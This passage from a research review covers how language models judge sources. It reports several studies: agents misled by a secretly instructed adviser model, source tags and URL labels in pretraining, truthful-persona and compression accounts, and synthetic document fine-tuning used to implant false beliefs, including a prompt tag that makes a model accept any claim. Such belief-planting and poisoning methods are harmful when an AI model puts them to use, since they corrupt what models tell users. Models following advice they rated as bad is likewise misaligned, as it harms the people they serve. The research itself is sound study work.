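Hearsay had a reliably smaller effect in 13 of the 15 set-ups, but the discount was modest, at about a fifth for gpt-6.1-sol. Nobody has established the right discount for these items, and an unnamed speaker with no apparent motive may deserve a good deal of trust about an everyday scene. Jhang also found that hearsay made some models more likely to move in the wrong direction, which a simple discount would not do. The experiment compares facts with anonymous reports and doesn't vary source quality, so it cannot show whether these models are better than GPT-5 at telling a good newspaper from a bad one. None of these studies includes the strongest models available at the end of 2026.

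More direct evidence about bad advice comes from tests of models released earlier in the year. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Grok 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8 27B as agents, which take actions to complete a task. The models had to find a safe game download among websites carrying viruses, pick the best offer from online listings that included a scam, or choose the one code change that repaired a security flaw. Another model, GPT-5, sent them suggestions under secret instructions either to help or to mislead.

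Without advice, the models' average success rates ranged from 67% to 74%. Good advice raised the overall success rate to about 91%, and bad advice lowered it by about 41 percentage points. The figures for individual models are rough because there were only 24 different tasks, but every model did worse with bad advice.

The researchers then asked the models to rate the suggested action from −1 (works directly against the goal) to 1 (the best possible step). Bad suggestions averaged −0.47 and good ones 0.54. The models could usually tell good suggestions from bad ones when asked, but often followed the bad ones anyway, much as Gemini warned about the fan-fiction document and then used it.

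A warning that the advice might be manipulative recovered about 18 points of the lost performance. Robinson and colleagues recovered 36 points with a program that forces the model to use its own judgement. The program asks the model, in separate conversations, which action the adviser recommends, how good that action is, and what the model would do without advice. It then uses Bayes' rule to update an estimate of the adviser's usefulness and compares that estimate with the model's usual success rate. The program follows the adviser if the estimate is higher, and the model's own choice otherwise.

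Both remedies also made the models reject some good advice, and they lost about 16 points with the warning and 17 with the program. The program's formulas show why, because if the estimate of the adviser's usefulness starts at 0.5, a suggestion rated 0.54 raises it only to about 0.57. A model that succeeds 70% of the time would then keep its own choice. In a task with a single decision, it would follow the adviser only if it rated the suggestion above about 0.89.

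## How the source of a text affects what a model learns from it

A model that misjudges the sources in its prompt could still have learned more from good sources than from bad ones during training. Training rewards only prediction, and the changes to the model that last are mostly those that also help it predict other texts.

True statements often help a model predict other texts. For example, a model trained on a local newspaper's report that a bridge has collapsed can better predict the bus company's notice of a diversion and a shopkeeper's complaint about lost trade. If the reporter made the story up, the report won't help in this way, because no other text will fit it.

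Learning a popular error also helps a model predict text. Suppose 1,000 web pages contain the same sentence about some fact, and 900 of them end it with the same mistake. Training lowers the model's average loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. With logarithms to base 2, a model that gives the mistake a 90% probability and the truth 10% has an average loss of 0.47. A model that gives the truth 90% and the mistake 10% has an average loss of 3.0, so training pushes it towards the mistake. Similarly, a person's star sign is very useful for predicting what a horoscope writer will say about them, even though it is unrelated to their character.

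Suppose 100 pages state a fact correctly and 900 repeat the same mistake. If the correct pages are all encyclopedia entries and the others are all forum posts, a model that recognises the kind of page can predict almost perfectly which version the page will give. The model has then learned the truth, the mistake and who tends to write each, but that doesn't determine which one it will tell a user who asks.

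### Two made-up sources

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2024; first released in 2023) tests whether a model can learn during training that one source is more useful than another, and then absorb more from that source. The experiments used Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, and a database of famous people.

The researchers wrote six questions about each of 4,000 people, covering gender, birth, death, region, occupation and nationality. They replaced most of the names with meaningless aliases. For example, a question might ask what "xyz" did, and the answer would be "Queen". Separate definitions gave the person behind each alias, such as Cleopatra for xyz. Every definition included one of two random six-character strings, which served as the names of two sources.

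In the first stage of fine-tuning, the model saw definitions of aliases, as well as questions and answers about the same aliases. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with the answers, and those with the second tag never did. For example, a definition with the second tag might say that abc was Socrates, although the answers placed abc in the United Kingdom. The definitions and questions were separate training examples, so the model could use a definition to predict an answer only if it had stored that definition. Only the definitions with the reliable tag were worth storing for this purpose.

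The second stage used new aliases for people who had not appeared in the first. It contained definitions with one tag or the other, but no questions. The researchers then asked the model about the new aliases, and it did better on those whose definitions had the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant over 20 repetitions.

The first stage had changed how the model learned from later text. The model had learned to reproduce both sets of definitions equally well, so it had not skipped the unreliable ones. The second stage had no questions to get right, so nothing in it rewarded the model for treating the two sets differently. The researchers call this change implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training produced it without any procedure designed to teach the model how to learn.

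The gap between the two tags was wider when the researchers asked the model directly for the name behind an alias. But on that question, a third tag that the model had never seen before did better than the reliable one, and the researchers could not explain why. This is a reason to be cautious about calling the result trust, since a reader who had learned to trust one source would hardly trust an unfamiliar one more.

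The effect became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters and was stronger in larger models. One likely reason is that a model can't detect a wrong definition until it has learned facts such as that Socrates did not live in the United Kingdom. The effect weakened as the batch size increased, meaning that training combined more examples in each adjustment of the parameters. It nearly vanished when each adjustment used the whole training set, but by then the model was doing worse on everything.

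### When the tag outweighed the evidence

Few real sources are always right or always wrong, so the researchers also varied how well the tags predicted whether a definition fitted the answers. When each tag was right half the time, the model ignored the tags and absorbed the definitions that fitted. When the reliable tag was right 95% of the time and the unreliable one 5% of the time, the model absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true definitions with the unreliable one.

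A source that is right 95% of the time gives a definition odds of 19 to 1 before the reader checks anything. But the training set also contained five answers about each alias. If the source defines xyz as Cleopatra while the answers describe a nineteenth-century Frenchman, a careful reader would sharply lower those odds. The training set contained enough evidence to catch the source's rare mistakes, but the model made too little use of it.

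Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose two mechanisms, which could both be at work. The first involves an example's gradient, which is the direction in which changing the model's parameters would improve its prediction of that example. Training in small batches is thought to favour parameters for which the gradients of different examples point in similar directions. After the first stage, learning a definition with the reliable tag might therefore also move the model towards the right answers about that alias. The researchers tested this on people who were not in the first stage, and found that the gradients of definitions with the reliable tag were better aligned with the gradients of the matching questions. The effect was weaker with large batches, which also fits this explanation, but performance fell in general, so this evidence is hard to interpret.

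The second proposed mechanism is selective retrieval, in which the model stores definitions from the two sources slightly differently and learns to retrieve only one kind when it answers questions. To test this, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity while it answered questions. In the standard set-up, the classifier could not identify which tag had come with an alias. The model is therefore unlikely to retrieve the source while answering and use it to judge the definition. If selective retrieval does occur, the source probably affected how the model stored the definition.

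*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), a study of inference to the best explanation, treats the experiment as an example of such inference. The source's reliability is the hypothesis, and the observations it explains are the answers that agree or disagree with the source. This usefully describes what the model achieves but leaves open how it does so.

In both descriptions, "reliable" means only that the source agreed with the rest of the training data. The answers in this experiment were true, but if they had repeated a popular myth, the useful tag would have been the one on definitions that fitted the myth. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could mislead a model this way. They also cite a 2024 result by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, who found that a model answered questions about useful documents better when they put a fixed string in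 front of those documents. In that study, a document was useful if its subject came up often, which has even less to do with truth.

### Adding the web address

Random tags and aliases differ greatly from real training data, and it is unknown whether the same effect occurs in ordinary pretraining. Web pages do have a source label, their URL, but developers usually remove it and train on the text alone.

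In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the name of the website, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each document for the first 90% of training. The model had to predict only the text that followed the name. They left the name out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without it. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens (words or parts of words) matched the average score of one trained without website names on 240 billion tokens.

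Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, used full web addresses and a different collection of text. Their model needed 60 billion tokens to match ordinary training on 100 billion. But after 100 billion tokens, it averaged only 47.8% over nine tests, compared with 46.7% for the ordinary model. Those scores came from prompts that included five worked examples, and without the examples the difference nearly disappeared (46.9% and 46.7%). The researchers also tried Gao and colleagues' method and found no gain over ordinary training, possibly because the data and tests were different.

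An address could help because the model learns which websites are accurate, or for other reasons. When Gao and colleagues replaced each website's name with a random code, the average score stayed at 56.7%, compared with 55.7% for ordinary training. The model evidently didn't need to know what the name meant. It could still have learned from the pages that the site behind a certain code was accurate, much as Pythia learned about the random tags. But short descriptions of each document's subject, such as "technology leader biography", worked almost as well, at 56.6%. A document's subject is weak evidence of its accuracy, so most of the benefit may come from sorting the documents into groups.

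The researchers offer two hypotheses. A model might learn to give more weight to useful sources, or it might just organise what it learns better, without identifying which sources are useful.

### Quality scores and parts of an address

Labelling documents by quality can help a model learn from fewer tokens, but in two studies the benefit depended on how fine the scores were. Fan and colleagues rounded the scores to 3, 4 or 5 and found no benefit. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) later kept one decimal place, and its model matched ordinary training on 100 billion tokens after 60 billion.

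| Label in front of each document | Average score on nine tests |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| Quality score, three levels | 46.6% |
| Quality score, finely divided | 47.3% |
| Subject and format, 576 combinations | 46.7% |
| Subject and format, described freely | 47.3% |
| Full web address | 47.7% |
| Only the "https://" at the start | 46.6% |
| Only the name of the website | 47.2% |
| Only the rest of the address | 46.9% |

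The quality score is a computer's estimate of how educational a page is. Even the finer version doesn't measure truth directly, because a clear and well-organised lesson can contain mistakes.

The last rows show that a full address supplies more than the identity of the source. It often ends with a short summary of the page, as in "/wiki/Bill_Gates", which lets the model guess some of the words that follow. This helps explain why the full address does better than the website's name alone. Adding the finely divided quality score to the address made the model learn faster at first, but this advantage had disappeared by the end of training.

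Labels can also do harm. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained models on artificial sentences. Five choices between two sets of rules determined the grammar of each sentence, so there were 32 possible grammars. Labels stated some or all of these choices for half the training sentences. The researchers then gave the models the beginning of an unlabelled sentence and checked whether they could finish it grammatically.

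| Tokens in the prompt | Trained without labels | Labels for three of the five choices | Labels for all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81% | 7% | 0% |
| 10 | 83% | 88% | 74% |
| 25 | 82% | 88% | 83% |
| 50 | 83% | 86% | 82% |

A model trained with full labels could not infer the grammar from five tokens, but it caught up when prompts were longer. This matches the finding that web addresses helped only when the prompt contained worked examples. If natural text behaves like these grammars, a model trained with source labels could be worse at recognising the source of a short unlabelled extract, such as a single sentence from a satirical newspaper.

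### Why the gains are not evidence of trust

Labels also let users steer the finished model. Gao and colleagues put different web addresses in front of questions, without giving the model worked examples. On a test of common sense, their model scored 54.7% with no address, 60.9% with a trivia website's address and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. The model seems to have learned that trivia sites tend to answer questions correctly.

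But the model may have learned only what a trivia site looks like. The researchers also used addresses they had made up, such as www.factquizmaster.com, and a full set of these raised the average score on ten tests from 56.7% to 57.2%. The invented sites had no reputation for accuracy, so a name that sounded right was enough, as it was with the invented university behind bixonimania.

Source labels help a model when a question has several valid answers, as "Who is the president?" does in different countries. This use is separate from telling truth from falsehood. *MAPLE* (2026) describes models trained on news with labels that include the place of publication. Keeping the labels in pretraining gave a modest but consistent benefit, and most of it probably came from the web address, which indicates the country and the outlet.

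Developers have begun to label training texts at scale. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on an open model, describes adding labels for content type, language, subject and source to each text. The model was trained to predict both the labels and the text for roughly the first 3.8 trillion tokens, and only the text after that. The stated purpose is to help the model learn more from the same data.

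To test whether a model has learned which sources are truthful, researchers would need an accurate source and an inaccurate one that cover the same subjects in the same style. They would pretrain the model on both, train it further on new claims from each that contradict the other's, and check which claims it repeated when the prompt named no source. The experiment with random tags comes close to this, but it uses artificial data. The studies of web addresses measured average test scores, which can rise for many reasons besides the model learning which sources are truthful.

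### Clusters of truthful authors

Models give true answers to many questions on which their training data disagree, even though most of that data came without any label. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, suggest that truthful authors resemble one another because they tend, for example, to write formally and to agree on certain facts. A model that recognises this group, which the researchers call a truthful persona, can predict what its members would write about a new subject.

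The first evidence comes from tests of Alpaca, a small chat model, on questions that tempt people to repeat popular misconceptions. A simple classifier could predict whether the model's answer would be truthful with up to about 70% accuracy, using only the model's internal activity while it read the question. The kind of author the model would imitate seemed to be partly determined before it began to answer.

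The researchers then fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers to most of the questions and tested it on the remaining 164, which concerned unrelated facts. Human judges rated 58% of its answers truthful, up from 32% before the fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on false answers instead lowered the share to 7%. Learning that blood type doesn't affect personality cannot teach a model about the climate, so the training must have changed something more general.

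That may have been a habit of answering "no" rather than a persona. The researchers note that many of the questions assume something false, and that "no" is often the right answer. On a different set of misconceptions, truthful fine-tuning raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Fine-tuning on false answers still had a clear effect, lowering the score to 31%.

To control who wrote what, Joshi and colleagues trained a tiny model from scratch on arithmetic by imaginary authors. Each arithmetic symbol had a true meaning and a false one. The true meaning might be addition, so that 3 and 2 give 5, and the false one subtraction, so that they give 1. Truthful authors used the true meaning 80% to 100% of the time, and untruthful authors used it at most 20% of the time. In the training data, some authors used all four symbols and others used only three. The researchers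 then tested the model's predictions of how the second group would use the fourth symbol.

When the training data contained a group of consistently truthful authors, the model expected an author who had been truthful about three symbols to be truthful about the fourth. In a second version, each fully observed author was truthful about only two symbols, with little overlap between authors. The model then predicted that the most truthful partly observed author would give a false answer about the fourth symbol, because the most similar fully observed author used that symbol's false meaning.

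This shows how a model could separate true statements from false ones, but it doesn't explain why the model would favor the true ones. The researchers had chosen at random which meaning of each symbol to call true. The model learned that there were two groups, and it extended an untruthful author's habits as readily as a truthful one's. In another test, the researchers could read both the true and the false answer from the model's internal activity, whichever kind of author it was imitating, so it apparently computed both and then selected one.

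### Does truth compress better?

That experiment gave the authors' identities, and both meanings were equally easy to compute. Joshi and colleagues left open whether true answers might be simpler to learn in real text. Krestnikov's *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026, posted in March and since revised) starts from that possibility.

Predicting text well is equivalent to compressing it, because text that a model predicts with high probability can be encoded briefly. One rule of multiplication covers every correct product, but a model has to memorise each random mistake because random mistakes follow no rule. If training favours what compresses well, it should favour correct answers over random errors. But it should have no such preference when the errors follow a consistent rule, because a false system can be as compact as a true one.

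Krestnikov trained models from scratch on problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each of the 5,000 problems in the main collection appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version the errors were random, and in another a single false rule produced all the errors for each type of problem.

The obvious test is to check whether the model gives the correct solution a higher probability than a wrong one. But suppose there are ten possible errors for a problem, and a model merely copies the frequencies in its training data. It gives 50% to the correct solution and 5% to each error, so the correct solution wins every comparison although the model has no preference for it. The effect is the same as in Price's lottery, where mistakes spread over many tickets hardly damaged a report. Krestnikov's corrected measure adds up all the possible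 errors:

share = P(correct) / ( P(correct) + sum of P(error) over every possible error )

On this test, a model that only copies frequencies scores 50%, however many errors there are. With random errors, a model with 86 million parameters favoured the correct solution in 87% of the simple comparisons but scored 59% on this test, a much weaker preference than the simple comparisons had suggested. Smaller models showed no preference on this collection, partly because they assigned probability to errors that never occurred in training.

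Models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters gave the following results on problems they had not seen.

| Wrong solutions in the training data | Share of the correct solution |
|---|---|
| None | 96% to 99% |
| Random errors | 54% to 57% |
| One consistent false rule | 49% to 51% |
| Errors that follow a pattern the model can learn | 43% to 45% |

In the last row, the last digit of one number in the problem determined which of ten errors was used. The correct solution's share fell below half, which could mean that the model had moved towards the false system or that its arithmetic had become less certain. When compared with only the error that the digit determined, the correct solution was still ahead, with a share of about 65% in a model with 474 million parameters.

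When a false rule was consistent, the model preferred whichever version was most common. It preferred the false rule in 72% of comparisons when 60% of the solutions followed it, and in 90% when 80% did. Krestnikov also tested consistent falsehoods in ordinary prose, replacing every "France" with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo" in Wikipedia paragraphs. Models trained on equal amounts of both versions showed no preference for the original.

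These results fit the compression account but do not establish it. If compactness were the cause, the model should be less likely to learn a false rule that takes more memory to store. Krestnikov tested rules with between 1 and 64 stored numbers, and the correct solution's share did not rise as the number increased. He has withdrawn his earlier claim that it does, and now treats compression as the motivation for the work rather than a measured mechanism. The simplest rule in that test is also an exception to the main finding. Although it was perfectly consistent, the correct solution had a share of 56%, and nobody knows why.

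### What happens to a coherent falsehood

Suppose half the texts about a mineral water say that it cures gout, all giving the same dose and explanation, and the other half deny it. On the compression account, the claim is no harder for a model to learn than its denial. If its supporters published more than its critics, the model would tend to favour the claim. If each supporter had given a different dose and explanation, the claim would have been harder to learn.

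On the truthful-author account, how a model learns a claim about a cure depends on who supports the claim. If its supporters also write that the Moon landings were faked, the model can associate the claim with that group and leave it out when imitating a careful doctor. If the claim appears in medical textbooks, the model has no reason to separate it from the rest of their contents, even if it is false. The model might treat a falsehood written in the style of careful authors the same way. Krestnikov summarises *Formality is Favored* (2024) as finding that models that learn from conflicting texts tend to follow the more formal and better-written version.

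The two accounts are compatible, and Krestnikov's experiments cannot distinguish between them. His correct and incorrect solutions had the same format and no authors, so a model could not link them to a group of authors. The truthful-author account therefore also predicts no preference for correct solutions over ones that follow a consistent false rule. It does not explain the modest preference for correct solutions over random errors, which suggests that predictability matters even when a model has no information about the source. A more direct comparison would attribute the false rule to an author who is also careless about other things, and check whether the model then stops following it.

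### Learning a belief from people's reactions

In all these experiments, the training text contained the claim itself. But writers also reveal beliefs without stating them, such as when they complain about a late bus. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (October 2026), Wu, Li and colleagues tested whether models pick up such beliefs.

The study used six beliefs people may hold about themselves: that they are worthless or worthy, unlovable or lovable, incapable or capable. For each belief, another model, GPT-4o, wrote 343 brief first-person reactions to everyday events. The events and questions were the same for all six beliefs, and words naming a belief appeared in at most 1.2% of the reactions. The researchers trained separate versions of ten open models, each version on the reactions for a single belief.

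They then gave the models 96 situations written by clinicians, each with six possible replies, one for each belief. Some of the questions were about things the training text had not covered, such as how the person would cope or why the event had happened. On these questions, the models chose the reply that matched their trained belief 31% to 41% of the time, up from an average of 17% before training. Versions of three models trained on neutral reactions to the same events did not show this shift. The trained belief also gained more than others of the same tone, so the models had not just become gloomier or more cheerful.

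The training also affected how the models answered factual questions. When "I don't know" was an option, the "incapable" version of a model chose it about three to six times as often as the "capable" version, on questions that both answered correctly when they had to give an answer. The incapable version's training text contained no factual questions.

The models appear to have learned something about the kind of person who would write such reactions, which fits the idea that models group authors by shared traits. But the beliefs in this study were about the self, and a model wrote the reactions to express them. The study did not test whether beliefs about the world spread in the same way. If they do, deleting every statement of a false claim would not be enough to keep it out of a model, because texts by people who took the claim for granted would remain.

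It did test whether it matters whose thoughts they are, using another version that presented the same sentences as the thoughts of someone called Sam. A human reader would take this to mean that the writer doesn't vouch for them, as with the newspaper that quotes a minister. In the three models tested, attributing the thoughts to Sam removed only about a fifth to a quarter of the shift. The training also changed the models' predictions about Jordan, a person the training text never mentioned.

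## Training on texts that the model can recognise as false

A language model can often identify an unreliable text when someone asks about it, but nobody asks during training. The model might therefore learn a document's claims even though it could have recognised the document as false. Researchers can test this by writing false documents, training a model on them and checking whether it treats their claims as true afterwards.

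A careful reader would learn almost nothing from such documents. Suppose a program wrote 40,000 articles that give 450°F as the standard temperature for baking a cake, when the real figure is 350°F. If it would have written the same articles whatever the standard temperature was, the whole collection has a likelihood ratio of 1. A reader who overlooked their common origin and treated the articles as independent could be badly misled. Even if each one seemed nearly worthless as evidence, with a ratio of 1.001, multiplying the 40,000 ratios would give about 2 × 10¹⁷.

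### Implanting a false fact

Synthetic document fine-tuning trains a model on many texts that another model wrote to support a chosen claim. If the trained model then answers and acts as if the claim were true, the claim is an implanted belief. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) implanted 24 false facts this way, mostly one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B, an open chat model.

For each fact, they started with an account, several paragraphs long, of a world in which it was true. In one account, traders unconsciously prefer prices based on the Fibonacci sequence, and the supporting evidence is an invented economist, a study of 14 million trades and a set of brain scans. A language model then listed types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, generated ideas for specific documents of each type, wrote them and revised them once. This produced 40,000 documents of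 about 500 tokens each, at a cost of roughly $80 per fact.

The researchers mixed the synthetic documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They put a short marker, which the model was not trained to predict, in front of each one. Without these two precautions, the model tended to mention the implanted fact when answering unrelated questions.

The facts came in four grades of plausibility. The cutoff is the date at which the model's original training text ends.

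| Grade | Example of a false fact | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science or history |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge, though it sounds plausible |
| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Reports of one recent event |
| After the cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing in the model's training text |

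### Measuring how deep a belief goes

It is hard to say what would count as a model believing any of this. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, a partial replication of earlier work on the method, argues that models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs that can be looked up. Slocum and colleagues therefore used three kinds of test to measure what they call belief depth, how closely an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in pretraining.

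The first test is whether the model uses the fact in tasks that don't mention it. For the cake temperature, the researchers asked it for code for a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast hot ovens wear out. Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged whether each answer fitted the false version or the true one. The results exclude ambiguous answers.

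The second is whether the belief survives a challenge. The researchers told the model that someone had just fine-tuned it on something false and that it should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that supported the fact and had Claude argue against the fact over four turns of conversation.

For the third, the researchers examined the model's internal activity with probes, simple classifiers trained to separate true statements from false ones. They trained the standard probes on general knowledge, then used them to classify statements about the implanted fact. A stricter version used a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, with 20 false and 20 true facts implanted at once. The researchers trained these probes on implanted facts as well as ordinary ones, so the probes could pick up any common feature that still distinguished the falsehoods, and tested them on a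 topic left out of training.

| Grade | Used in tasks | After a challenge | Strict probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | Less often | Often abandoned | Identified as false |
| Subtle | Usually | Usually kept | Identified as false |
| Before the cutoff | Usually | Usually kept | 3 of 5 passed as true |
| After the cutoff | Usually, but the untrained model often agreed too | Usually kept | All passed as true |

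The challenges were necessary because a much shallower method, putting a persuasive case for the false fact in the prompt, also did well on the tasks. A model prompted this way used the fact in its work but often gave it up when challenged. Fine-tuned models tended to argue back, citing details from the invented account.

A probe that identifies a fact as false does not prove that the model disbelieves it. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise far more often than ordinary web pages, and Slocum and colleagues suspect that the strict probe relied on this difference. The true implanted facts partly controlled for such clues.

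Longer reasoning had almost no effect on belief in tests on Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, at lengths of up to about 1,200 tokens. The model changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. In one example, it recalled that 350°F is common advice for cakes but still settled on 450°F.

A model's belief could also depend on the question it is asked. The model trained on the false law of gravity used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text containing it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues more generally that an implanted belief may still be role-play or depend on context, and that checking for it is as hard as checking for any other belief in a model.

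Later users of the method had more trouble getting models to act on what they had learned. Højmark and Scheurer of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, report in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* (2026) that models often recalled a fact when asked but didn't use it in a task. For example, documents about European regulators preferring defensive programming might not affect how a model rewrites a particular piece of code. Documents about that kind of code worked better. They also removed the marker, and sometimes the ordinary web pages, so that models would recall the fact more readily.

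### Documents that look machine-written

Slocum and colleagues tested whether the model had mistaken the documents for real ones, which would have made these results unsurprising. They asked the original Llama to rate how machine-written 40 of the training documents looked, from 1 (human) to 10 (synthetic). On most of the six topics, it rated them as highly synthetic. Its ratings were often nearly as high as for documents explicitly labelled as synthetic. Training on the unlabelled documents still changed its answers.

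After training on a topic, a model rated the synthetic documents about it as more human than the original model had. Two of the topics were a false result for a 2022 vote on abortion in Kansas and a false account of how an American drug for the nerve disease ALS won approval. For these, the trained models rated the synthetic documents as more human than a sample of ordinary web pages.

The change could have two causes. Training may have made the claims more credible to the model, just as a reader who believes that the Kansas vote went the other way has less reason to think that somebody made up an article reporting it. The model may also have adapted to the documents' style, in which case it should give lower ratings to synthetic documents on topics it had not trained on. The contrast between topics suggests that content played a part, since the same procedure produced all the documents but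 only those with more plausible claims ended up looking more human than web pages.

Other signs of reliability also had little effect. The researchers rewrote the documents to cite famous people and institutions, to cite believable invented ones, or to cite nobody. Belief was about the same in all three versions. In the experiments with random tags, by contrast, a model absorbed more from the source that had agreed with the rest of its training data, but there it had evidence about each source's record and not only a name. Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened belief somewhat on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear.

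How consistently and directly the documents supported the claim mattered more. Paraphrases of a single account were enough to change the model's answers to direct questions, but a wider range of documents made the model much more likely to use the claim when reasoning about something else.

The claim's initial plausibility also mattered. Before training, the researchers estimated it by prompting the model to rate the claim from 1 to 10 and by measuring the probability the model assigned to the false answer in multiple-choice questions. The rating was a fairly weak predictor of later belief, while the probability explained close to 60% of the variation between facts on most tests. A model's rating of a claim may therefore be a poor guide to how easily training can change its answer.

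### Documents labelled as false

A model that recognises a text as synthetic may not recognise it as false, because machine-written documents can be accurate. In the next experiment, the researchers therefore put a notice at the top of every document stating that someone had inserted the document into the training data to make models believe something false. A longer version of the notice also summarised the false account and identified which parts were wrong. Another version called the text "a fake document from Makebelievistan".

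When asked directly, models easily spotted the notice and concluded that the document was untrustworthy. Training on the labelled documents still implanted the subtle facts and the pre-cutoff events almost as well as before. The labels clearly weakened belief only in the egregious facts. Making the notice more conspicuous did not change this pattern.

The experiment may understate the labels' effect. For the more plausible facts, 10,000 unlabelled documents were enough to produce a high level of belief on the simpler tests, but the labelled experiments used the full-sized collections. Even if each label had removed three-quarters of a document's effect, 40,000 labelled documents might still have produced as much belief as 10,000 unlabelled ones. Belief in egregious facts kept rising with more documents, so a weaker effect per document would be easier to detect for those facts, and the labels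 did visibly affect them.

One result from the hardest test counts against a discount that large. In this test, the model reads full accounts of the true and false versions and decides which is more likely. Scores also kept rising as the number of documents grew, but the labels had little effect on them for the more plausible facts. Training on 500, 2,000 and 10,000 labelled documents would show how much the model discounts each one.

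Explaining synthetic document fine-tuning to the model did not weaken the implanted belief either. In one version, the researchers trained the model on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post explaining the method before training it on the false documents. In another, they put the post in the prompt of a model that already had the belief.

### Pretending that a claim is true

A different frame did prevent the model from absorbing the facts. The researchers trained the model on conversations in which the prompt gave the false account, stated that it was false, and told the model to pretend it was true. When they then removed the prompt and asked ordinary questions, the model no longer gave the false answers, even for plausible facts.

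| Training text | Frame | Effect on the implanted belief |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Notice that the content is false | Weaker only for egregious facts |
| Documents | Notice, summary of the false account and list of errors | Weaker only for egregious facts |
| Documents | Summary and instruction to pretend | None left for egregious facts, and much weaker on the hardest test |
| Conversations | Notice that the content is false | Weaker only for egregious facts |
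| Conversations | False account and instruction to pretend | None left for any grade tested |

Slocum and colleagues think that pretending lets the model store the information separately from what it uses to answer truthfully. Training would then adjust the part of the model that plays roles and leave its usual, truthful way of answering unchanged. They offer this as a likely explanation but have not shown that the model contains such a part.

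A simpler possible explanation is that the model can work out most of the reply from the false account in its prompt. Training changes a model most where it predicts badly, so it would do less to store the account in the model's parameters. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the longer notice on the documents also summarised the false account and the model still absorbed the fact, although that summary was shorter than the full account and documents differ from conversations. One test would be to train a model on conversations that include the full false account and a notice that it is false, but no instruction to pretend. If the model still did not come to believe the account, the instruction would not be essential.

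Training a model on ordinary synthetic documents also has a different effect from telling it to pretend. When the researchers told the original model to pretend, it gave the false answer to direct questions but did badly once they also told it to examine its own reasoning. The fine-tuned models mostly kept their answers, which is evidence that they were not just pretending.

The labels had only a weak effect. Similarly, models largely absorbed the first-person thoughts attributed to Sam, despite the frame.

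### Is the judgement missing or ignored?

Slocum and colleagues offer two explanations for why the model learned from documents it could identify as fabricated. The model may not judge whether the documents are true during training, or it may do so without the judgement affecting what it learns. The ratings in their study can't distinguish between these explanations, because they come from separate conversations in which someone asked the model to judge the documents.

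The training task makes both explanations believable. It rewards only prediction, and a notice that the document is false does not make the false temperature harder to predict. Training would adjust the model to assign the document a higher probability even if the model had correctly identified the falsehood.

*Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) describes a way to look for a model's unspoken judgement that a text is false. It uses the Jacobian lens, a tool that translates activity in the middle of the network into the words that activity would make the model more likely to produce. Sutradhar and Roger counted how many of the top ten words were ones such as "false", "wrong" or "mistaken". In Qwen3-8B, an ordinary small chat model, the average count before the user had asked anything was 0.53 just after the model read a false fact in its prompt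 and 0.007 after a true one.

So a model can register a falsehood just by reading it, which weakens the first explanation. But those statements were single sentences in a chat prompt, and many were implausible. A 500-token news article formatted like training text might not produce the same signal.

To separate the explanations, researchers could take this reading while the model processes each training document. They would use true and false documents, with and without a notice, to distinguish a reaction to the claim from a reaction to the notice. If the signal never appeared, the judgement would be missing. If it appeared, but documents with a strong signal changed the model's beliefs as much as others of similar plausibility, the model would be making the judgement without using it. Researchers could also strengthen or suppress the signal during training and see whether belief changed,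 since a correlation alone could reflect how plausible each claim was to begin with.

A researcher who measured only after training could wrongly conclude that the model had never detected anything wrong. Sutradhar and Roger also fine-tuned separate models on one false fact each. These models had an average count of 0.006 on their own facts and 0.32 on facts implanted in the other models. Training had apparently removed the warning for the claim it taught, just as it had lowered Llama's ratings of how synthetic the documents looked.

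Existing results show exceptions to both explanations. Labels weakened belief in egregious facts, and instructions to pretend prevented it, so something about the frame can affect what the model learns.

### A tag that makes any claim true

Sutradhar and Roger mainly wanted to avoid training a new model for every false fact, so they tried to make one model accept whatever claim appeared in a special tag in its prompt. Each training example had a fact in the tag, followed by a document that assumed the fact was true. They trained their main version of Qwen3-8B on about 500,000 such examples covering 1,025 facts. Some of the facts were true, so that the model would not learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood. They also included ordinary requests with no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant fact in the tag, paired with the original model's answers.

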